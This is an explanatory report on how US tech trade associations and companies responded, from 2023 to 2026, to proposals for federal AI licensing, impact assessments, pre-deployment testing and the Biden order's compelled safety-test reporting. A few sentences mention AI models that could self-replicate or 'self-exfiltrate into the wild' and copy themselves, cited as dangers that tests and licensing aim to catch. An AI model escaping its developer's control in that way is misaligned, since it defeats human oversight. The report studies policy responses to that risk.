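# US tech trade associations on mandatory federal AI testing and pre-deployment review

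## The six associations and the forms of federal oversight they were asked to accept

Companies fund trade associations to lobby for positions they can agree on. In Washington, six of these associations represent most large American technology companies: the US Chamber of Commerce, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and TechNet. Since 2023, members of Congress and two presidential administrations have proposed ways to oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The proposals range from voluntary guidance to a ban on releasing a model without the government's permission. As of December 2026, several bills to regulate frontier models are before Congress, which has enacted none of them.

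### Whom the associations represent

The US Chamber of Commerce represents many industries besides technology. In 2016 it called itself the largest business group in the world and put the number of businesses it stood for at over 3 million, according to DeSmog's *US Chamber of Commerce*. That figure counts the businesses whose interests the Chamber says it represents, rather than dues-paying members. Most of those businesses will buy AI but never train a model.

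BSA represents companies that sell enterprise software, meaning software for other businesses. Its July 10, 2026 letter to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee listed 44 members, including Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce and SAP (BSA, 2026). A few, such as OpenAI and Cohere, are best known for the models they train, but many more sell software for accounting, design, security or office work.

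Of the six associations, NetChoice and CCIA are the closest to the internet platforms. NetChoice began as a coalition of online businesses that faced barriers to e-commerce, and NetChoice's *About Us* lists limited government among the group's principles. It had grown to 30 members before it and CCIA sued Florida and Texas over their content moderation laws. CCIA, founded in 1972, is older and has a broader membership that includes communications firms as well as technology firms. CCIA says its members employ more than 1.6 million people.

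ITI covers the whole technology supply chain. Its senior vice president Mike Flynn told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that it represents 80 companies, including chipmakers, frontier AI labs, cloud providers and application developers. Flynn (2026) argued in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* that regulating models also changes how cloud companies plan data centers and so how many chips they buy. TechNet's *Our Story* describes a network of chief executives and senior executives in fields from AI and e-commerce to energy, venture capital and finance. TechNet's *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* puts its membership at 100 companies. Some companies belong to more than one of the six associations. OpenAI, for instance, is a member of both BSA and ITI.

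### How an association arrives at a position

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's board of directors determines its policy positions. Below the board, according to the Chamber's *Policy Committees, Councils and Task Forces*, more than 2,000 volunteers from companies, other organizations and universities sit on committees and working groups, one of which deals with AI. TechNet holds a monthly meeting on federal policy, and its lobbyists argue for what its *Benefits of Membership* calls "member-endorsed positions". Although their procedures differ, the associations all face much the same pressure when drafting a position. They have to satisfy dozens of companies, so they tend to remove whatever an important member won't accept, and the provisions that remain usually place little burden on any member.

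One of the seven priorities in BSA's July letter concerns frontier models. BSA accepted that safety measures "may be appropriate" for models that pose material national security risks, and asked for a narrow scope. A maker of accounting software and a frontier lab can both agree to that. BSA did not mention third-party audits or government approval of releases in the letter, although Congress was considering both that summer. Perhaps the members disagreed, or BSA's staff saw no advantage in raising the subject. An outsider cannot tell which, so an association's silence is poor evidence of either support or opposition.

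An association can claim consensus without unanimity. In September 2026 ITI urged Congress to drop three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment from the annual defense bill. The AI developer Anthropic supported all three and quit the association, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. ITI attributed the departure to the "broad consensus position" of its membership. Consensus also becomes easier to reach once a dissenter leaves, and some associations have deliberately removed members to that end. *Who Governs the Business Association?* (Egerod, Libgober and Thieme, 2026) recounts how the Financial Services Roundtable, a lobby for large financial firms, changed its bylaws in 2017 and forced out 37 companies, nearly half its members.

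It is reasonable to suspect that the biggest members steer trade associations. Egerod and colleagues assembled data on American business associations, starting from a list of 2,532. Many of those whose rules they examined give members equal votes, but some weight votes by resources or let the board choose its own successors. Dues commonly rise in tiers, so a handful of firms can supply a large share of the budget, and larger and more politically active firms are overrepresented on boards. *One Voice, But Whose Voice?* (2013), an older study of 148 associations, found that an association's spending rose when profits fell at the four largest firms in its industry, while profits across the whole industry made no difference. These patterns come from many trades and cannot show that Google or Microsoft shaped any particular letter on AI.

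Companies may also like an association because it obscures which members want what. Toenshoff (2025), in *Collective irresponsibility*, argues that firms leave unpopular positions to their association but argue for popular ones themselves, so that they get the credit. The evidence comes from lobbying on climate policy. In a survey experiment in four European countries, people became less willing to buy from a company after learning that it had lobbied against climate measures, but the effect was much smaller when an industry association had done the lobbying. How far this applies to AI is uncertain. The mechanism depends on customers who can refuse to buy from a company over its lobbying, which fits consumer platforms better than BSA's members, whose customers are mostly other businesses.

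### Six forms of oversight and one imaginary model

Suppose a company has finished training a large model and plans to release it in 60 days. The company's tests suggest that the model is very good at finding software flaws, a skill useful for both repairing programs and attacking them. The form of oversight in force determines what happens during those 60 days. The six forms below are listed from least to most binding.

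Voluntary guidance leaves everything inside the company. The main American example comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has two parts. The first describes a trustworthy AI system: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias under control. The second part divides the work of managing risk into four functions:

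- govern: decide who in the organization answers for risk, at every stage of a system's life
- map: work out where the system will run and whom it could harm
- measure: test for those risks and track them
- manage: rank the risks and act on them

NIST added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024 and is now revising the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. For the hypothetical model, the company's safety team works through the four functions and records its findings. Nobody outside the company has to see the model or the findings. The framework has no pass mark, and only the company's managers can delay the model's release.

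Under a voluntary testing agreement, the company gives government testers access to the model some weeks before day 60. The testers work for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. They try to make the model break into practice systems, report what they find, and may well urge a delay. The company decides whether to delay, and it can decline to hand over its next model.

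Compelled reporting legally requires a company, whether or not it consents, to send an agency documents such as its test results or notice of a serious incident. Officials read the documents and can penalize a company that files late or falsely, but they do not examine the model itself and cannot stop its release. BSA objects to making this kind of disclosure routine. It argues that regular filing burdens companies and spreads trade secrets more widely, which makes leaks more likely, and that regulators should instead ask for documents when they see a potential violation. The concern about leaks is serious, since an unreleased model's test results could help an attacker. But regulators would have very little evidence of a potential violation when nobody outside the company has used the model. BSA does leave room for narrow incident reports on frontier models, for example after someone steals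 a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work.

In a third-party audit, an outside organization checks whether the company's safety practices are adequate and whether its staff follow them. The auditor reads the safety plan, questions staff and looks for records of the tests that the plan requires. The law determines whether the auditor gets access to the model and when audits take place. If audits are annual, the last one may have taken place before the imaginary model existed, and the company can release the model on the basis of that audit. An unfavorable report can embarrass the company or alert a regulator, but it doesn't block the release unless a statute requires a favorable report first. The 2026 House bills provide for government-licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The license allows them to conduct audits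 but does not serve as government approval of the models they audit.

Under mandatory government evaluation, officials choose the tests and run them on the model itself. If they find on day 40 that the model can break into a hospital's network unaided, but the law requires only testing, the company may still release it on day 60. The official warning would remain on file and would interest plaintiffs and reporters. Timing matters almost as much as the findings. Where a law requires testing to be complete before release, a backlog at the agency delays the model even though nobody has refused it. Congress could set the testers a deadline and let the company release the model after that date, but some models would then be released before testing was finished.

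The strictest form of oversight is approval, or model licensing, which requires a developer to get the government's permission to train or release a model. A somewhat weaker form lets the developer release a model unless officials block it in time. The two can look alike in a summary of a bill, but if an agency is too short of staff to act in time, the model is held back under licensing and can be released under a blocking power. Export licenses are separate and govern what a company may send or sell abroad.

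In this debate, "pre-deployment review" covers any examination of a model by the government or an outside body before release, whether or not the examiner can block the release. An association can therefore praise review under a voluntary agreement and oppose it in a statute without contradicting itself. A single bill may also combine several forms of oversight, such as reporting, audits and testing.

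### Which models, which companies and which government

Every binding form needs a rule about which models it covers. This is usually a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which the law applies. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If 100,000 chips each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would reach that threshold in about 29 days.

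With a compute threshold, a company knows in advance whether the law will apply, but compute is a crude measure of danger because better methods get more ability out of the same number of operations. BSA wants a high threshold together with an evaluation of capabilities, so that the law covers only models with material national security risks. The evaluation would exempt a large but harmless model, but it would not bring in a small and dangerous one, which would already be exempt for falling below the compute threshold. BSA does not say who would run the evaluation, which would have to happen before anyone knows whether the law applies. If the developer runs it, the developer decides whether the law covers its own model. If the government runs it, the definition itself introduces a form of mandatory testing.

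A law must also specify which company has the duty. The developer builds a model or system, and the deployer uses it with customers or staff. BSA adds the integrator, which modifies a system or builds it into another product, and argues that each should answer for what it can see: developers for design and training, integrators for their changes, and deployers for use. The principle is hard to fault, since a lab cannot watch how a bank treats loan applicants. But for an association whose members include frontier developers, it also supports placing duties on those members. When the worry is that a model can help someone build a weapon, the developer knows most about it and is often the only company able to fix it before release.

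The distinction between developer and deployer explains the role of impact assessments in the associations' proposals. An impact assessment is a company's own documented review of the risks of using an AI system for a particular purpose, such as hiring or lending. A bank that used the imaginary model to screen loan applications would examine and document whether the system treats similar applicants alike, what data it relies on and how customers can appeal. This assessment may catch a good deal of unfair treatment, but it takes place after the model has left the developer and is not suited to finding out whether the model can attack a power grid.

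The remaining question is whether federal rules displace state rules, which is known as federal preemption. Suppose a federal law gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and a state allows three. Under full preemption, the federal rule replaces the state's, and the company has 15 days. Under floor preemption, the federal rule is only a minimum, so the company must still meet the state's three-day deadline. The strictest state would then set the practical standard for a model sold nationwide. BSA asks Congress to preempt state obligations on both the development and the use of AI. The associations have a practical interest in preemption as well as a principled one. TechNet, for example, engaged on 808 bills of all kinds in 2025 across the states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico.

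The FRONTIER Act has moved toward letting states set stricter rules than the federal ones. The July version would have stopped states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand, but Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text had not yet been released. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

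## The 2023 licensing proposals and the offer of impact assessments instead

The best-known early proposals for model licensing came from companies that would have needed the licenses. On May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Microsoft soon backed the idea, and two senators adopted it. IBM opposed it. The trade associations, some of which had both supporters and opponents among their members, mostly talked about other things.

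### What Altman, Microsoft and two senators wanted to license

Altman's written proposal was more tentative than the spoken one. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above some level of capability. Unlike licensing, registration alone would not let the government refuse a release. Altman also wanted developers to test such models before release, with outside help, and to publish the results. A broad group of experts and organizations would write and update the standards.

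He gave no figure for the threshold. At the hearing, he said the agency should block, for example, models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", as SecurityWeek quoted him. Such a model could copy itself from its developer's computers onto others.

OpenAI already did some of what Altman proposed. It had tested GPT-4, then its most advanced model, for more than six months before release. Outside experts had examined what the model would reveal about conventional and unconventional weapons, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had checked whether it could carry out certain actions on its own. A license would have legally required OpenAI and its competitors to do some version of this testing. Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker were among those who supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

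Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, endorsed Altman's call nine days later in a policy paper, *Governing AI*, and added many details. The company thought existing law was mostly sufficient for applications, such as a bank's loan software, but it wanted licenses for the most capable models and for the data centers that train and run them.

Under Microsoft's plan, a developer would notify the regulator before a large training run and look for dangerous capabilities. The developer's staff and outside experts would test the model, which would have to pass several checkpoints before release. How widely the developer could release the model would depend on the remaining risk, and the developer would have to keep monitoring it afterward. The model could run only in a licensed data center, whose operator would have to meet security standards and, in sensitive cases, check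 who was using the model. The operator might also have to report any computing job that looked like a large training run.

Microsoft admitted that it did not yet know how to define which models should need a license. It suggested starting with a compute threshold, despite the weaknesses of that measure, and switching soon to a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which would last longer but needed more research. According to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*, Microsoft president Brad Smith expected the new agency to define the class of models. Microsoft offered the government its technical knowledge to help with the definition.

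In September 2023 the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a short framework for legislation. According to Blumenthal's office, an independent oversight body would license developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and developers of models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Licensing facial recognition developers went well beyond Altman's proposal. A small company with a modest face-matching model would have needed a license because of how its customers used it.

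To get a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers. People harmed by an AI system could sue. The senators did not explain what would happen if a model did badly in its tests. Read literally, the framework made a license depend on having a testing program, whatever the tests found. The senators also did not define "sophisticated". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, observed that the government would first have to define the key elements of a licensing system. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was more enthusiastic. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* urged lawmakers to write the licensing plan into law.

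### IBM's case for regulating uses

IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, testified alongside Altman in May and argued for nearly the opposite. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), she compared AI to a wrench. People use wrenches to build both desks and airplanes, but airplanes face stricter rules because of what they do, regardless of the tools used to build them. Montgomery asked Congress to regulate AI the same way, by identifying its riskiest uses and applying the strictest rules to them. She said that regulating the technology apart from its uses would be "a serious error".

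IBM still asked for a fair amount of regulation. Under its proposal, companies would have to conduct impact assessments for higher-risk uses, showing how their systems performed in tests for bias, and attest that they had done so. Deployers of high-risk systems would keep monitoring and retesting them. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine, and developers would disclose technical information about their models and training data.

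A week after the hearing, Montgomery also argued against a new agency in an op-ed for The Hill, *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*. It gives the example of the Federal Railroad Administration, which understands railroads far better than a new AI regulator would. IBM preferred to build up AI expertise in every existing agency and have a central group of specialists, without regulatory power, advise them.

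IBM's first principle, as IT-Online printed it, was "Regulate AI risk, not AI algorithms". In Inquirer Business' *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI*, IBM argued that a licensing regime would be "a serious blow to open innovation" and might let industry capture the regulator. In her written answers to senators, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) also asked for federal preemption of similar state laws and for enforcement by expert agencies instead of private lawsuits. The trade associations make both requests too.

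The case for regulating uses is persuasive when the harm depends on the setting. The same model might rank songs for a music app and applicants for a mortgage lender, and only the lender needs to worry much about a ten-point difference between two groups of people.

### What the associations told Congress

On September 12, 2023, two Senate subcommittees, one from Judiciary and one from Commerce, held hearings on AI. At the Judiciary hearing, Smith (2023), in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, called the Blumenthal-Hawley framework "a strong and positive step" and supported its licensing plan. Smith thought the risks of the most capable models were too important to leave to companies' own rules. At the Commerce hearing, BSA chief executive Victoria Espinel presented a plan for AI legislation without mentioning licensing.

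BSA had 39 members at the time, including Microsoft and IBM but not yet OpenAI. Microsoft supported licensing and IBM opposed it, so BSA could hardly take a side without contradicting one of them. That is probably why Espinel left out licensing, although the hearing was about transparency and she may simply have kept to the subject.

Espinel (2023), in *Testimony of Victoria Espinel*, told senators that voluntary best practices, including the ones BSA had published in 2021, were no longer enough and that Congress should legislate at once. She said the law should require companies that develop or deploy AI for high-risk uses to run a risk management program, carry out an impact assessment every year, and publicly certify that they had done both. Trade associations don't often ask Congress to put new duties on their own members, but BSA had commercial reasons to do so. Most of its members sell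 to businesses, and Espinel argued that businesses would buy AI only if they trusted it.

ITI was in much less of a hurry to legislate. In *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer*, Strayer (2023) asked the government to review existing law before writing more. Strayer pointed out that civil rights law already covers discrimination and product liability law covers injuries from unsafe products, and supported new legislation only for specific harms that existing laws didn't cover or addressed inadequately. As a start, Strayer recommended that policymakers look at how companies were using the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and consider writing it into federal contracts.

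Strayer also reminded senators that ITI had criticized the impact assessments in an earlier bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. ITI had called the requirements premature and so broad that they might cover every algorithm, including many unrelated to AI. It objected to that bill's wording and timing, and might have accepted a narrower rule. Still, the offer of mandatory impact assessments came from BSA and IBM, not from the whole industry.

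The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was closer to ITI. Its commission on AI, led by two former members of Congress, one from each party, published its report in March 2023, two months before Altman testified, so it could not have been responding to him. In a 2024 summary of the report for the Senate, the Chamber said the commission wanted Congress to evaluate existing law and fill the gaps according to risk. The Chamber didn't discuss licensing in that summary. It wanted Congress to pass a national privacy law before any law specific to AI. The Chamber, NetChoice, CCIA and TechNet had no witness at the Commerce hearing, so the hearing doesn't show what they thought of licensing.

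### A hiring tool under BSA's plan

A hypothetical hiring tool illustrates what BSA was offering. A frontier lab trains a general model and sells access to it. A software company uses the model to build a tool that reads résumés and scores applicants, and a hospital chain buys it to hire administrative staff.

The first step is to decide whether the use is high-risk. Espinel proposed that high-risk uses include systems that determine whether someone is eligible for housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, insurance or access to places open to the public. Hiring is on the list, so the software company and the hospital chain would both have duties. A tool that only drafted job advertisements would probably fall outside it. If the tool recommends 50 applicants and a recruiter makes the final choice, a company could argue that the recruiter "determined" the outcome. Congress would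 have to close that gap, since few employers let software make the final hiring decision.

Next, each company would be newly required to set up a risk management program. It could use the NIST framework for this, though doing so would stay voluntary.

The companies would then carry out their impact assessments. BSA distinguishes between developers and deployers, and the software company, as the developer, knows how it built the tool. Espinel said bias can enter a system through the choice of what to predict, the training data, the labels people attach to the data, and the conditions in which customers use the product. Suppose the software company tests the tool on the résumés of 500 men and 500 women with similar qualifications, and the tool recommends 300 of the men (60 percent) and 180 of the women (36 percent). The women's rate is three-fifths of the men's, and federal hiring guidelines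 generally treat anything below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact.

The software company traces the problem to the tool's target. It had set the tool to look for people who resembled long-serving employees, and the tool had learned to mark down anyone with a career gap. After the target is changed, the tool recommends 290 men and 260 women, and the women's rate rises to about 90 percent of the men's. The assessment records the original problem, its size and the fix.

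The hospital chain, as deployer, would look at what the software company cannot see. It might discover that recruiters never open the résumés of applicants with low scores, though the software company had assumed a person would read every one. It would also check for complaints and for any change in who applies. Both companies would repeat their assessments the next year.

Each company would publicly certify that it had met the requirements, but Espinel did not ask Congress to make companies publish the assessments or send them to an agency. A rejected applicant could learn that an assessment existed, but would not see the 60 and 36 percent figures. In 2026, BSA still opposed routine filing of the assessments.

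Espinel's plan named no agency to enforce the law and no penalty, and it did not say whether individuals could sue. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a company that falsely certified an assessment, but that would do little about a company that carried out a real assessment carelessly. Existing discrimination law would still apply to the hospital chain's decisions. IBM favored agency enforcement without private lawsuits, and the Chamber wanted the same for privacy law. Blumenthal and Hawley would have allowed private suits.

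Espinel's best example shows both the value of assessments and the problem with keeping them private. Many hospitals used an algorithm to find patients who needed urgent care, and it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. The developer had used past healthcare spending to estimate future need, but Black patients had historically had less access to care. A competent assessment would have questioned using spending this way early on. But a team of researchers exposed the flaw in a published study, and BSA's plan gave researchers no access to anything. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would have given independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate models.

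### What an assessment of a use would miss

BSA's plan applied to companies that develop or deploy AI for high-risk uses. The frontier lab in this example arguably does neither, because it sells a general model. The software company knows that the model can score résumés, but it has no reason to ask whether the model can also help someone culture a pathogen or break into a power company's network, and it probably lacks the expertise to find out. The hospital chain has even less reason to ask. Every company using the model could complete an excellent assessment each year without anyone testing for those abilities.

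Espinel told senators that nobody should use AI to facilitate cyberattacks or cause physical harm, but the proposed duties applied only to the listed eligibility decisions, which do not include building a weapon. Adding weapon-building to the list would not help much, because the deployer would be a criminal or a hostile government and would not complete an impact assessment.

IBM's wrench analogy has the same problem. A wrench doesn't give its owner the knowledge to build the airplane, but part of the worry about frontier models is that they could give users knowledge and skills they lack. A developer can check for these before anyone uses the model, as OpenAI and its outside experts did with GPT-4 before either hearing took place.

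Sam Gregory of the human rights organization WITNESS, who also testified at the Commerce hearing, raised a different objection. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-600* records his warning that risk-based rules give companies a lot of responsibility and may miss the people already most exposed to harm. He spoke mainly about deepfakes and asked for testing before release, third-party audits, and human rights impact assessments both before and after release. A law could easily require both impact assessments and tests of the model itself.

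In the associations' best reply, Espinel acknowledged that wider debates about AI would continue, but argued that Congress need not settle them before acting on existing harms. A law on hiring and lending doesn't prevent a later law on frontier models. In 2023 biased software was already affecting patients, while much of the case for licensing concerned what future models might do. Congress also had a workable template for impact assessments, because three states already required them under their privacy laws and seven more soon would, whereas nobody had run a licensing system for general models in the United States.

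A licensing agency would also have needed to define a passing result. Strayer asked for government-funded research into how to test AI models, which suggests that ITI considered the methods immature. Microsoft, which made the most detailed case for licensing, admitted that it had sometimes learned the limits of a model's abilities only after releasing it to some users. An agency that relied on such tests could approve a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, written the week of Altman's testimony, described the licensing plan as not "ready for prime time".

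Strayer told senators that, by one estimate, the cost of training compute falls by 70 percent a year, and concluded that developers could easily leave countries with strict rules. The estimate is also a reason to doubt licensing. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost less than $3 million in three years, so licensing the few companies at the frontier would provide only some time before many others could build an equally capable model. That time could still be valuable, for example to repair vulnerable software before thousands of people have the means to attack it. But a fixed compute threshold would cover more developers each year, and a rising one would leave out models that had needed a license a few years earlier.

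These were good reasons in 2023 not to make every release depend on a test score, but they are much weaker reasons not to test at all. An imperfect test can still reveal a serious problem, and a developer can run it and report the result before anyone agrees on a passing score. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 took roughly this approach, requiring reports but not a license. BSA's testimony proposed nothing equivalent for general models, so its plan was a reasonable response to discrimination but did little about the danger Altman had raised.

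### Whether licenses would protect incumbents

Many others shared IBM's second objection, that licensing would shelter the leading companies from competition. When Microsoft published its paper, Fortune (2023) reported fears of "regulatory capture", in which large companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. People were naturally suspicious because two of the leading companies were asking for the licenses. An article in The Conversation made a similar argument against a new agency, and recommended the NIST framework and the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill built around impact assessments. Some people outside the industry therefore also preferred BSA's kind of solution.

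Licensing could protect incumbents in several ways, some more plausible than others. The simplest is by raising costs. If tests, lawyers and delay added $5 million to the cost of every licensed model, costs would rise by 1% for a company spending $500 million on a model, but by 25% for a newcomer spending $20 million. A high threshold for licensing would largely solve this problem by exempting the newcomer. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework raised more concern on this point than Altman's proposal because it would also have required licenses for makers of models for high-risk uses, many of them small companies.

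Developers' influence over the rules is harder to prevent. Microsoft offered to help governments decide which models needed a license and what a developer must do to get one. A new agency would have had few other sources of that knowledge. Even without bad intent, leading developers could have steered it toward tests they already passed, because those were the tests they knew how to run. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff. These rules would stop officials from leaving immediately for jobs at licensed companies, but they would not give the agency its own expertise.

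Microsoft also had a direct interest as a seller of cloud computing. If frontier models could run only in licensed data centers, the established cloud companies would probably be the first to qualify. Microsoft addressed this in advance by saying that developers and other operators could earn licenses for their own facilities, though doing so would be expensive.

The objection is strongest for developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Microsoft wanted developers to monitor their models after release and run them only in licensed data centers, with checks on customers in sensitive cases. Developers cannot do this once other people have the weights. On a strict reading, a highly capable open model could never have received a license, and companies that sell access to closed models would have lost a class of competitors. Smith acknowledged in September that the effect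 on open-source models needed more thought. But the restriction also has a safety purpose, because nobody can recall a published model after discovering that it helps people make weapons. Congress therefore could not remove the harm to competition without giving up some of that protection.

The critics of licensing also had commercial interests. IBM sells AI to other businesses and had announced a new AI platform, watsonx, a week before Montgomery testified. Impact assessments also have fixed costs. A software company with 30 employees that sells a single hiring tool would have to produce one every year, and each of its customers might have to as well. A licensing law with a high threshold would affect a handful of very rich companies, while BSA's plan would affect thousands of ordinary ones. The objection that compliance costs favor large firms therefore applies to annual assessments as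 well as licensing, and Espinel did not propose an exemption for small businesses.

The companies' later behavior is weak evidence against the idea that licensing clearly benefited the leading developers, since they would then have been expected to keep asking for it. By May 2025 Altman was instead telling senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his 2023 testimony. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted Smith as saying that the government lacked the tools it needed but should not be "heavy-handed". Hawley and Blumenthal had meanwhile continued without the companies. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes the bill they introduced in September 2025 for government approval of advanced models. Perhaps OpenAI and Microsoft concluded that licenses would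 do them more harm than good. They may equally have stopped asking because policymakers had lost interest in AI safety for a while and were unlikely to agree.

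## Compelled reporting of safety tests, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, less than six months after Altman asked senators for a licensing agency. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered many subjects, including fraud, competition and job losses. Section 4.2(a) was the most important part for frontier developers. It required the Commerce Department to make them report their training runs and the results of their safety tests.

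### The order and the Defense Production Act

A president usually needs a statute to impose a duty on private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law meant to keep American industry ready to supply the military. The act lets the president demand reports and inspect records "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether industry can support national defense. An earlier order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that also runs export controls.

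Section 4.2(a) compelled disclosure but did not require approval, so a company could have reported poor results on every test and still released its model. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2024) noted that the later rule "does not by itself restrict these activities", although the information might lead to more regulation. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter, writing on Mondaq (2024), warned that a company that failed to notify the government could face compelled production of the information or criminal prosecution.

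BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a rule to make the reporting routine and gave the public until October 11 to comment.

### What developers would have reported

The proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) covered any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second and very fast connections between machines. Even at 40 percent of its maximum speed, a cluster at that limit could reach the training threshold in about a month. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a threshold of 10^23 operations.

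BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them large technology companies. The training threshold was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule mostly concerned the next generation of models.

Every quarter, a company would email BIS about any covered training run or new cluster, including those it planned for the next six months. A notice due on April 15 would cover plans up to October 15. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. The questions had to address four subjects:

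- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did in response
- anything else that bore on the model's safety or reliability, or on national security

BIS was especially interested in the results of tests of whether a model could help people outside governments obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events through software tools, or copy itself. But the proposal asked for the results of tests a company had run. It did not prescribe the tests or set a passing score, so a company that tested very little would have had little to report, though officials could have noticed the gap and asked about it.

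The schedule also allowed a company to release a model before it had to report a dangerous ability. Suppose the developer of the imaginary model from the first section finishes training on August 1, discovers the model's hacking ability in late August and releases it on September 30. The company would already have answered questions about the training run, but the answers that followed its July notice would have been due by mid-August, before the discovery. Its next notice would be due on October 15. Even if BIS sent its questions the same day, the answers would not be due until November 14, 45 days after the release. Officials would have learned of the problem before the release only if the company volunteered it or BIS happened to send a follow-up question at the right time.

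The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, recommended regular reports at an interval based on how long large training runs usually take, and extra reports whenever something significant and unexpected happened (*Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC*, 2024).

### Who rejected the scheme and who asked for changes

Of the six associations, only NetChoice is on record as rejecting the order outright. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, called the order "a back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy" in *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*. He predicted that it would keep new competitors out of the market and leave investments at the mercy of officials. Szabo did not mention the reporting duty, and his point about new competitors fits that duty poorly, because a startup would have had nothing to report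 without an enormous training run or computing cluster.

BSA (2023) welcomed the order, praising its support for the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and repeating the request for legislation on high-risk uses, but did not comment on compelled reporting. TechNet also responded favorably. Its chief executive, Linda Moore, said in a statement that addressing AI's "genuine risks" was crucial to developing it responsibly, and the association attended the signing ceremony. Neither statement amounts to an endorsement of section 4.2(a), which was a small part of a long order.

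The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was more guarded. In its *AI EO Timeline* (2023), executive vice president Tom Quaadman called the order "a step towards" a risk-based framework but complained that agencies' deadlines were too short for proper consultation. A CCIA release from the same day mentioned the order only in connection with copyright. Public searches turn up no statement from ITI.

NetChoice's members Meta, Google and Amazon also belonged to industry groups that welcomed the order, according to Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order, sparking agency work* (2023). Because the same companies belonged to groups on both sides, neither NetChoice's criticism nor the other groups' support is strong evidence of what any one company thought about reporting its own test results.

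When BIS asked for comments on the proposed rule a year later, CCIA and the Chamber both responded on the last day and asked for changes. CCIA (2024) said it supported the effort to ensure that powerful models were safe and reliable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) expressed less support but did not ask BIS to withdraw the proposal. Public searches found no comments from BSA, ITI, NetChoice or TechNet, though any of them may have filed one.

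BSA and NetChoice commented in April 2024 on a different Commerce proposal, which would have required cloud providers to report on foreign customers' use of the providers' computers. NetChoice (2024) argued that parts of it could stifle AI innovation and burden the providers. Because the proposal concerned reporting on customers, the comments are weak evidence of what either association thought about developers reporting on their own models.

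### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

The most basic objection was that Congress had never authorized such a scheme. Szabo accused Biden of using worries about AI to expand presidential power over the economy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that the order imposed new burdens "without Congressional authorization" (Chilson, 2024). Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a group that campaigns for smaller government, called the rule an abuse of the Defense Production Act and asked BIS to withdraw it.

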